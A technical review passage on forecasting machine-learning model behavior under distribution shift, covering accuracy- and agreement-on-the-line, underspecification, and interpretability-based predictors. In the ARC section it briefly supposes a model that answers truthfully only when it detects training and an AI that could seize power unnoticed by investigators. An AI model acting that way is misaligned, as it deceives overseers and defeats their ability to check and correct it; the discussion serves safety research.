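In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is small, on the order of 1/√d. All the classifiers therefore lie near one line with slope α/γ. But if someone chooses Δ with knowledge of the models, the last term can be large and differ from model to model, and the classifiers may no longer lie near one line.

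Miller and colleagues also found shifts without a clear line. Models that detected tumors with 95% accuracy in tissue images from the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. For small photographs with random noise added independently to every pixel, R² was 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, which fits their theory. Pretraining on other data can put a model on a different line, as it did for wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

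### Agreement on the line

Fitting the accuracy line requires labeled deployment data, which would usually make the forecast unnecessary. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to estimate the line without those labels, using agreement, which is how often two neural networks give the same output. Across more than 20 benchmarks and hundreds of independently trained networks, agreement followed a line when accuracy did and not otherwise. When both followed a line, the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept, but this match appeared only for neural networks.

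The simpler of their two methods measures the agreement of every pair of models on training-distribution inputs and on deployment inputs, fits a line to the probits, and uses that line to convert each model's known accuracy into a forecast. For the new set of small photographs, the agreement line has slope 0.857 and intercept −0.205, so a model with 95% accuracy gets a forecast of 88.6%, compared with 87.9% from the accuracy line. The second method, ALine-D, also uses each model's own agreement with the others and requires at least three models. The table shows some of its results, with errors in percentage points:

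| Shift | R² of accuracy line | R² of agreement line | Error of ALine-D | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, new set | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet, new set | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tumor images, new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife, new camera locations | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

A forecaster could have used the agreement line to anticipate trouble on the last two shifts without any deployment labels. The models can also be snapshots saved during a single training run. With such snapshots, Baek and colleagues got an average error of 2.2 points on the small photographs and 3.6 on ImageNet.

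Proposition 1 still applies, so nothing guarantees that the two lines coincide. Suppose that, in the running example, many models output the color, but each flips its answer at random at its own rate. Each model's rate is the same in training and deployment, so each pair of models agrees equally often in both. The agreement points lie exactly on a line with slope 1 and intercept 0, which predicts that every model will keep its training accuracy. In fact, a model that never flips falls from 95% to 10%, and one that flips 10% of its answers falls from 86% to 18%. The models with higher training accuracy do worse in deployment.

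### When higher accuracy predicts worse performance

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which region was misleadingly correlated with the label, some with random errors in the labels and some without. When the labels contained errors and the models fitted every training example, models that were more accurate on the training distribution tended to be less accurate on the shifted data. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker with noisy labels when the models did not fit every example.

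Their explanation is that a model can fit a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the task. Each detail has little effect on the model's output on the training distribution, but a shift that moves many of them in an unfavorable direction can change the output. In their simulations with noisy labels, adding data raised accuracy on the training distribution but lowered it on the shifted one, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize.

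Benchmarks may make failures of accuracy on the line look rarer than they are. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives conditions under which a shift would expose a model's reliance on a misleading feature, and proves that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. An earlier version, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes the condition as a correlation that reverses or becomes sufficiently weak. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that detects collapsed lungs by the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. The model would miss untreated patients, but a test set in which most patients already have tubes wouldn't reveal this. If most benchmarks lack such shifts, the many benchmarks that show a line are weak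 evidence of how often one will hold in deployment.

Salaudeen and colleagues found the reversed subsets mentioned earlier in benchmarks where models' accuracies on the original and shifted data have a strong positive correlation. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 across all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Because they searched for such subsets, some reversal might arise by chance, but they tested the subsets on models not used in the search. Random subsets of the same benchmarks kept a strong positive correlation. The reversed subsets ranged from more than three quarters of the X-rays to about 6% of a set of sketches.

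### Language models

Similar regularities hold for language models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned several pretrained language models to answer questions and found that they all lay on one accuracy line, which closely matched the agreement line. The paper suggests this happened because their pretraining data were similar. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another. It found that the pretraining data determined the trend, while size, training settings and even large differences in architecture generally mattered little. A new model with a different pretraining mixture may therefore follow a different trend, and outsiders seldom know the mixture.

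Agreement between language models may also be becoming a weaker sign that they match a human standard. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences that models and human readers pick out of a text. Two models from 2024 agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as two readers did, and two models from 2026 about 4.4 times as much. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but only to the level found between two readers. The task has no correct answers, so the study doesn't measure accuracy.

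Confidence estimates for language models have improved, though a shift still removes their guarantees. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates a model's confidence using agreement between its answers. When the language of the questions changed between calibration and testing, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, versus 0.14 for the model's own word probabilities. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds deployment performance, rather than giving a single estimate, under shifts in variables that a model can't detect from the text. With deployment labels, the same bound shows how strong the omitted variables must have been.

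Internal activations may also contain some information about accuracy. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) found that a model's internal representations are, on average, more spread out on sets of questions where it gets more answers right. This held for three sizes of model on three additional datasets. But in one set of results for the smallest model, the measure of spread rose only from 0.190 to 0.194 as the share of correct answers went from 30% to 100%, too little to estimate accuracy with any precision.

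### Forecasts for one new model or one new shift

When many similar models have been tested on a shift, their accuracy on the shifted data sometimes falls close to a line when plotted against their accuracy on the training distribution. In that case, a new model with the same training data and an ordinary training method will probably fall within a few points of the line. Its accuracy under the shift can then be estimated using only its accuracy on the training distribution, which is useful for choosing between candidate models.

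The line has to be estimated separately for each shift. In Baek and colleagues' results, the slopes for shifts with a strong accuracy line ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, and the intercepts varied too. The forecaster therefore has to measure agreement on the new unlabeled inputs and assume that the accuracy line matches the agreement line. A scattered agreement plot is a good reason to distrust the forecast, but a straight one is weaker evidence in its favor, since models that share a misleading feature can also produce it.

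A small labeled sample is a much better check on this kind of failure. In the running example, the color-following classifier would get about 5 of 50 labeled deployment inputs right, while ATC's forecast implies about 40. Fifty labels are enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, though too few to distinguish 85% from 90%.

Even an accurate forecast of average accuracy is almost no help in predicting rare misbehavior. An estimate that is off by one percentage point could miss a hundred harmful replies in every 10,000. Miller and colleagues' explanation for the line also assumes that nobody chooses the shift with knowledge of the model, but users do this when they search for prompts that make a particular model misbehave.

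## The argument for looking at the weights

Forecasts from data treat the model as a box with inputs and outputs, and each needs an assumption about how deployment resembles training. Interpretability researchers hope to forecast behavior from the model's own computation. Few of them write the hope out as an argument, but it seems to need six premises:

1. Training data leave off-distribution behavior open, because models that fit the data equally well can behave differently on other inputs.
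2. The weights fix the model's output on every input.
3. Some description of what the weights compute is much shorter than a list of outputs.
4. Someone can find that description at an acceptable cost.
5. A description found on training inputs stays true on shifted ones.
6. The forecaster knows enough about the shifted inputs to apply the description.

### Equal test scores, different behavior

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar error on the training distribution. If those models behave differently on other inputs, a developer who selects by test accuracy gets one of them more or less at random, so identical training runs can make different mistakes. Rule B in the running example fails instead because using color gives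 higher training accuracy than using shape, so every competent training run should make the same mistake.

One of their examples uses a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which infected people infect others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Infections at first grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. Setting β = 0.25 and D = 20 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does setting β = 0.7 and D = 2. With the first pair, 48% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, less than 5% is. Anyone who can see the fitted values of β and D can tell which peak the model will predict, but not whether the prediction is right.

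D'Amour and colleagues found similar ambiguity in large networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. Accuracy on standard test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard photographs did not clearly predict its score on the pixelated ones.

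Accuracy varied less between copies under other shifts. On photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. But two copies gave different labels to 51% of these photographs on average, compared with about 25% of standard photographs of the same kinds of object. Individual outputs can therefore vary between training runs even when average accuracy is stable.

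McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples from the training distribution. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. The models were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories of test, so they differed mostly in one habit, treating shared words as a sign of implication.

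The weights of these models contained information that their test scores did not. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the models relying on shared words and the models using syntax in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

Underspecification also affects recent models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a speech recognition model's word error rate varied by 0.04 points across six seeds on recordings like those in training, and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. For a larger model with three seeds, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points, though the smaller range on Common Voice may partly reflect having fewer seeds.

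There is some evidence that scale helps. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. After an early period of divergence, larger models slowly became more alike again, while smaller ones did not. Agreement was less reliable on infrequent words than on frequent ones, which is discouraging for predicting behavior on rare inputs.

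Even an ideal agent's behavior in training would not fully determine its behavior after a distribution shift. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned exactly how well each treatment works in training and always picks the one it expects to work best. In training, treatment 0 succeeds for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. In deployment, patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of training patients had naturally. The paper constructs two internal models of the disease that agree on everything observable in training. In one, treatment 0 succeeds for 20% of patients on the drug and treatment 1 for 80%. In the other, treatment 0 succeeds for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. The AI's choice in deployment depends on which model it has learned, and we cannot tell which from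 any record of its training behavior.

Training behavior does sometimes rule a decision out. In this example, the AI's expected advantage from treatment 1 over treatment 0 is at least

P₁(z, success) + P₀(z, failure) − 1,

where P₁(z, success) is the probability that a training patient on treatment 1 has blood pressure z and recovers, and P₀(z, failure) is the probability that one on treatment 0 has blood pressure z and does not. This comes to 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so treatment 0 might still look better to the AI. The bound can be positive only if more than half of the training patients already had blood pressure z, which would make the shift fairly mild.

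### What the weights settle

A model's weights and the code that runs them determine its output for every possible input, including inputs outside the training support. For a language model, they determine the probabilities of the next word, apart from small hardware effects from batching. This is almost true by definition, but it fails if the weights keep changing while the system is in use.

In the running example, suppose one model outputs the sign of 0.4·X1 + 1.2·X2 and another outputs the sign of 0.1·X1 + 1.2·X2, where X1 is the shape and X2 the color. The last row of the table shows an image with a faint tint, which never occurs in training.

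| X1 | X2 | 0.4·X1 + 1.2·X2 | 0.1·X1 + 1.2·X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| +1 | −0.2 | 0.16 | −0.14 |

Both models follow the color on all four training inputs, so their outputs are identical and no score computed from those outputs can distinguish them. Both have a training accuracy of 0.95, which would not reveal the reliance on color to a developer who had never thought of color as a feature. The developer could see that reliance immediately in the weights.

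The models behave differently when the colors are faint. The first follows the shape whenever the color's strength is below one third, and the second only when it is below one twelfth. If every deployment image had a color strength of 0.2, the first model would follow the shape and the second would follow the color. With the usual deployment probabilities, their accuracies would be 0.85 and 0.10. Someone with the weights could have predicted which feature each model would follow without seeing any faint images. The weights alone would not have been enough to predict the accuracies, which, as with rule B, also depend on how often the color matches the label in deployment.

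### Short descriptions and the causal model theorem

Anyone who has the weights can run the model on one input at a time, so examining the weights helps only if it predicts the model's behavior with less work than running each input. In the model with two weights, comparing the color's strength with a threshold replaces an endless list of outputs. Whether a network with billions of weights has a similarly useful description, and whether that description is practical to find, depends on how well methods for computing expected behavior from weights scale.

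*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that gives one reason to expect compact structure in capable agents. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so that one can calculate what happens when something changes one of them. The theorem concerns an agent that observes some variables and makes a decision, and whose utility depends on the decision and the environment. It assumes that the decision doesn't change the environment, as when a classifier labels an image, but that the best decision depends on what the environment is like.

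The shifts replace the value of a variable with some function of that value, for example by flipping it or setting it to a constant. They can also apply several such changes at random with chosen probabilities. The agent knows which shift has occurred. Let π_σ be its rule for making decisions under shift σ, and suppose that for every such shift

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | best rule for σ] − δ,

so that its average utility U is never more than δ below the best possible. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's decisions across all the shifts determine an approximate causal model of the variables that influence the utility. The model is exact if δ = 0, and for small δ the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find near-optimal decisions under these shifts.

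The proof recovers the probabilities from the points where the agent changes its decision. In the running example, suppose an optimal agent has to guess the label without seeing either feature. With probability p, someone sets the shape to +1, and otherwise they set the label to −1. The label is then +1 with probability 0.85p, so the agent's guess changes from −1 to +1 when p passes 0.5/0.85, or about 0.588. An observer who finds this switching point can calculate that setting the shape to +1 makes the label +1 in 85% of cases.

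None of this shows that anyone can read the causal model off the weights. Richens and Everitt recover it by observing the agent's decisions under a very large set of shifts, and a forecaster who could do that would already have the forecasts. They describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, but a long table of a function's values can also be informationally equivalent to a short formula that nobody knows how to find. The theorem doesn't specify where in a network the causal model would be or in what form. It also assumes that the agent performs well under all the shifts, so it doesn't guarantee that there is a causal model to find in the networks that will fail, which are the ones a forecaster worries about most.

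Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the idea to agents whose actions do change the environment. If an agent handles goals of up to n steps, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its choices determine the probability P of each transition between states to within

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The error is at most about 0.11 for P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1. They prove that no useful bound exists for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Their procedure gives the agent choices between pairs of goals, so an observer could use it before deployment. But it too relies on the agent's choices instead of its weights, and it assumes that the environment's transition probabilities never change.

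Experiments provide more direct evidence that a network's representation of its world can be readable. Richens and Everitt cite work on a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations. When they edited this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for board states outside the training distribution. Knowing in advance what an Othello board looks like surely helped the researchers find the representation.

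### From training inputs to deployment inputs

Researchers seldom work out what a large network does from its weights alone. They usually record activations on sample inputs and describe the pattern, so a description can be underspecified in the same way as a model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that makes a translation model choose masculine Spanish words. In the paper's imaginary training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, so the data fits equally well whether the neuron detects doctors or males. Only a doctor detector implies that the model will use masculine words for a female doctor. Some published descriptions have failed when researchers tried them on new data.

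A forecaster with a correct description of the model may still need to know something about the deployment inputs, depending on the question. They need to know how often each relevant kind of input occurs to predict how often the model will misbehave, but not to show that no input will make it misbehave. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) discuss a claim of the second kind, that a network contains no mechanism that would cause it to behave badly on purpose. They think a strong version of this claim would require substantial progress in dividing networks into parts and describing what the parts do.

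Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses the problem of unknown inputs in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026). In the comments, he accepts that his approach will have to describe the real world with hypotheses learned from data, and that it will matter how well those hypotheses generalize. Even a forecaster who completely understood the model would therefore still have to learn about the world from data.

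### How strongly researchers hold the hope

Sharkey and colleagues, whose survey combines the views of researchers from many organizations, write that accurately predicting a model's behavior in new situations without understanding its internals is difficult and "arguably impossible." This claim is too strong for average accuracy under mild shifts, which can often be predicted to within a point or two from how much models agree with each other. It is more plausible for rare behaviors and for inputs chosen by an attacker. They are more cautious about whether studying internals will succeed. They don't know how much of a real network's computation could be turned into clean symbolic code, or how long that code would be, and they consider formal proofs about large general systems well beyond current methods.

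Lee and colleagues argue that if claims about a network's internals were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, researchers could use them to anticipate failures before testing revealed them. They rate four families of methods against these standards. None meets all three, and none rates higher than "maybe" for predictiveness.

ARC plans to find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will generalize, and use those predictions to build a better training objective. Christiano argues that if researchers understood why a model's answers are accurate in training, they could predict when accuracy will fall. For instance, the model might answer truthfully only when it detects signs that it is in training.

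He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which is roughly the premise that a short description exists. He puts the chance that finding such explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena at below 50%, and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. He still considers the project worthwhile as a backup, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

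The explanations Christiano has in mind are mathematical objects for estimating probabilities, and people might not be able to read them. An explanation of a chess program should let researchers predict how often it wins with less computation than playing many games would take, but it would not teach anyone the rules of chess. The premises about short descriptions and the computation they require could therefore be true for computers even if no person could understand the descriptions.

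### Which behaviors matter

A reader of Christiano's statement objected that, even if all six premises were true, the weights would determine what a model computes but not which of its computations matter to people. Following an instruction literally can be helpful in one situation and negligent in another, depending on what the person wanted and on facts outside the model. A complete account of the network would allow countless ways of classifying its behavior and would not show which one people care about.

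In his answers to other readers, Christiano replies that people would supply a precise question and use the explanation to estimate the answer. For a chess program, the estimate would never mention "trying," but the predicted chance of winning would drop in games where the program wasn't trying to win. For an AI that might seize power, he suggests asking how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. He admits that this fails if the AI could take over in a way that investigators would miss, and that his ideas about properties without a good definition are far from complete.

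The reply mostly succeeds for forecasting. Running the model to measure how often a behavior occurs also requires someone to write a test for that behavior, so the objection applies equally to ordinary evaluations. The reader who raised the objection accepts that mechanistic explanations could provide strong assurance about bounded properties, such as whether a system has accessed data it shouldn't have. The objection is more serious for ARC's further aim of training models on the forecasts, because the training objective would leave out whatever the questions left out.

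## Internal patterns as predictors of off-distribution behavior

Researchers can look for clues to a network's off-distribution behavior without fully describing how it works. They can, for example, measure an internal pattern on training inputs, then check whether models with that pattern behave differently on unfamiliar inputs from models without it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this on hundreds of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

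### Counting or nesting

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data? |
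|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | True | True | Yes |
| `(())))` | False | False | Yes |
| `())(` | True | False | No |

The training data contained only strings on which the rules agree, so this is a deliberate case of underspecification. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested each model on 1,000 strings like `())(`, on which the rules disagree. A model that follows the nesting rule labels all of them false, and one that follows the counting rule labels all of them true.

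The models had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly. Another 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, but only three of them followed it perfectly.

Eighteen one-layer models instead classified an unfamiliar string as true if it began with an opening bracket. This shortcut would mislabel half of the false strings in training, so the models can't have been relying on it there. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. None of the one-layer models trained with weight decay used it. If their explanation is right, a mechanism with no detectable effect on a model's outputs on the training distribution can still determine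 its behavior outside that distribution.

### Reading the rule from attention

At each position in a string, an attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each position. These models give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the weights each head assigned at that marker.

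Li and colleagues call a position a violation if the string up to that point has more closing brackets than opening ones. In `())(((`, only the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more weight than every other position, or if it gives every violation less weight than every other position. They call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the training-distribution strings that contain both violations and other positions.

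Nearly all models with hierarchical heads had at least one of two types of these heads. A violation-detecting head always gives violations more weight. A sign-matching head gives violations more weight if the last bracket is itself a violation, and less weight otherwise. In `())(((`, the last bracket is not a violation, so a violation-detecting head gives the third bracket the most weight and a sign-matching head gives it the least. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both.

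A forecaster could predict that a model will follow the nesting rule if it has at least one hierarchical head on training-distribution strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the rule on more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Of the models that followed the rule this often, 32% had no such head, so the forecaster would have missed them.

Li and colleagues also compared it with other predictors using AUC-ROC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen positive case (here, a model that nests) higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Where a predictor needed fitting, they fitted it on some of the models, and they scored every predictor on the remaining models.

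| Predictor | Random split of the models | Models with an unseen depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If a forecaster has already tested models with the same settings, the settings alone predict the rule better than anything inside the network. For untested settings, they are close to useless, but the attention patterns still have some predictive value. The hierarchical-head test drops from 0.85 to 0.73, probably because it loses easy comparisons with one-layer models, which have no hierarchical heads and never learn to nest. Poor fitting can't explain the drop, because the test involves no fitting.

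The general statistics, which include the largest attention weight and the share of weight on the last tenth of the string, are not specific to brackets. Yet they predicted the rule slightly better than the heads that Li and colleagues had chosen for their meaning.

A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. From "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb (here "does") is also the main clause's auxiliary, so a model can produce the right question with a rule that moves the first auxiliary to the front or one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and moving the main clause's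 auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

Here the predictive pattern was a head in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of training-distribution sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and about 76% of those generalized by the main-clause rule. They made up 85% of all the models that followed the rule. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models, or 67%, followed it. Finding the head therefore raises the estimated chance that a model follows the rule from 67% to 76%, while not finding it lowers the chance to about 40%. The AUC-ROC was 0.76.

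Li and colleagues measured this head on sentences from the training distribution, where the main auxiliary always comes first. Their test therefore can't distinguish a head that looks for the main auxiliary from one that looks for the first auxiliary. Only the correlation across models connects the head with the main-clause rule.

### Removing the predictive heads

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, removing their attention patterns should make models nest less. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head in a model weight all available positions equally. This ablation reduced accuracy on training-distribution strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had much larger effects on unfamiliar strings. Models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less often after the ablation, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more often. The sign-matching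 pattern therefore predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though the pattern made the model follow it less often. Ablating one head at a time gave the same result, with smaller effects.

This surprising result depends on sorting heads by what they do on the unfamiliar strings, which a forecaster would not have. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by what they do on familiar strings, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. The two ways of sorting differ because some heads behave differently on the two kinds of strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently gave more weight to violations on unfamiliar ones.

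Across models, the effect of ablation on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that a network may contain backup mechanisms that compensate for an ablation on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. If ablating a mechanism does no harm on training data, that is therefore only weak evidence that the mechanism doesn't matter. In the English experiment, ablating the predictive heads changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point on both kinds of sentence, so those heads seem to have neither helped nor hurt.

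The bracket task is artificial as a forecasting problem, because anyone who suspects that a model might count brackets when it should check their nesting can test it on `())(`. Attention patterns would be most useful when nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs to try, but Li and colleagues knew the two candidate rules in advance and looked for heads related to one of them. They also note that individual heads play a less isolated role in larger models, which would make the same analysis harder.

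### Swapping activations on a price question

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted which of a language model's answers are correct, working mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One task consists of questions like "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $3." A simple procedure answers them with two checks. The lower check is true if the price is above the lower bound, the upper check is true if the price is below the upper bound, and the answer is yes if both are true.

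To find out whether the model computes these checks internally, Huang and colleagues use interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on a base question, such as the one above. The lower check is false, the upper check is true, and the answer is no.
2. Run it on a source question, such as whether a $6 item costs between $2 and $9. Both checks are true.
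3. Run the base question again, but replace part of its activations with the matching part from the source run. If that part carries the lower check, the answer should change to yes.

The part in question is usually a set of directions in the space of activations. Let r_base and r_source be the activations at one place in the two runs, and let the rows of a matrix V be perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap replaces r_base with

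r_base + VᵀV(r_source − r_base),

which changes the component along those directions and leaves the rest alone. An optimization procedure adjusts V until the swapped runs give the answers that the two-check procedure predicts. Huang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 pairs of questions that the model had answered correctly. They located the lower check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12, both at the word fragment that holds the whole-number part of the item's price. The model may also take a shortcut and answer no without using the upper check if the lower check is false.

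### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model still uses this mechanism on a new question. Suppose the currency symbol has changed, and the model answers that a £9 item costs between £8 and £12. If it used the mechanism to reach this answer, both internal checks must have come out true.

1. Take the activations for the lower check from the run on the new question.
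2. Insert them into runs on old questions that the model answered correctly. Where the lower check was false and the upper check true, the answer should change from no to yes.
3. Record the share of swaps that give the expected answer.
4. Do the same for the upper check, using old questions on which the lower check was true.

With k swaps, the score is

(1/k) Σ 1[answer after the swap = answer that the procedure implies],

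where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If only half of the swaps work, the new question has probably not produced a clear internal "above the lower bound", and the model's yes may have come about in some other way. The method treats a low score as a sign of a wrong answer. It assumes that a model which answers a kind of question consistently does so by one mechanism, and that answers reached without this mechanism are less likely to be right.

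Value probing takes less compute than counterfactual simulation because it needs no swaps at prediction time, whereas counterfactual simulation has to run the model k extra times for each answer. Value probing trains a linear classifier on old questions to predict the value of a check, true or false, from the activations along the directions in V. On a new question, the score is the classifier's confidence in the more likely value. Low confidence can mean that the activations lie between the two values, or far from anything in the classifier's training data. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

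Both methods need the new input, and counterfactual simulation also needs the model's answer to it, so it predicts only whether that answer is correct. This could help a company decide which answers a person should check, but it can't predict before release what users will ask.

### Results on five tasks

The other four tasks vary in how well researchers understand the mechanism. In the names task, the model reads a sentence in which one of two names is repeated and has to output the other. In the countries task, it names the country a city is in. The exam task is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The only part of its mechanism that researchers know is the step that selects an option. In the refusal task, the instructions forbid the model to answer questions about Harry Potter, and a correct response reveals nothing about the books.

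For each task, Huang and colleagues changed the prompts in two ways that reduced the model's accuracy but left the task the same. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They compared their methods with two older ones. The first, confidence, uses the probabilities that the model gives to its own output. The second, a correctness probe, is a linear classifier trained on right and wrong answers to predict correctness from activations. They took the activations from either the last token of the prompt or the locations that carry the causal variables.

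The table gives AUC-ROC for all five tasks and for seven of the ten changes. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, each row shows whichever version scored higher.

| Task and prompts | Confidence | Probe, end of prompt | Probe, causal variables | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Prices, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
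| Names, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| Names, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Countries, familiar | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.924 |
| Countries, another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Countries, examples all from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exam, familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
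| Exam, distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Refusal, familiar | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
| Refusal, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Refusal, rephrased prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes, with an average AUC-ROC 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. High scores on familiar data can mislead. On the price task, both probes scored 0.955 on familiar data but fell to 0.627 and 0.693 when the currency symbol changed, while counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. Even the probe on the causal variables lost most of its advantage over chance, so knowing where a feature is located isn't enough, and the swaps used in counterfactual simulation also test whether the feature still has the expected effect on the output.

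One series of tests varied the strength of the shift. In the countries task, the prompt began with two example cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, confidence scored 0.739, and counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

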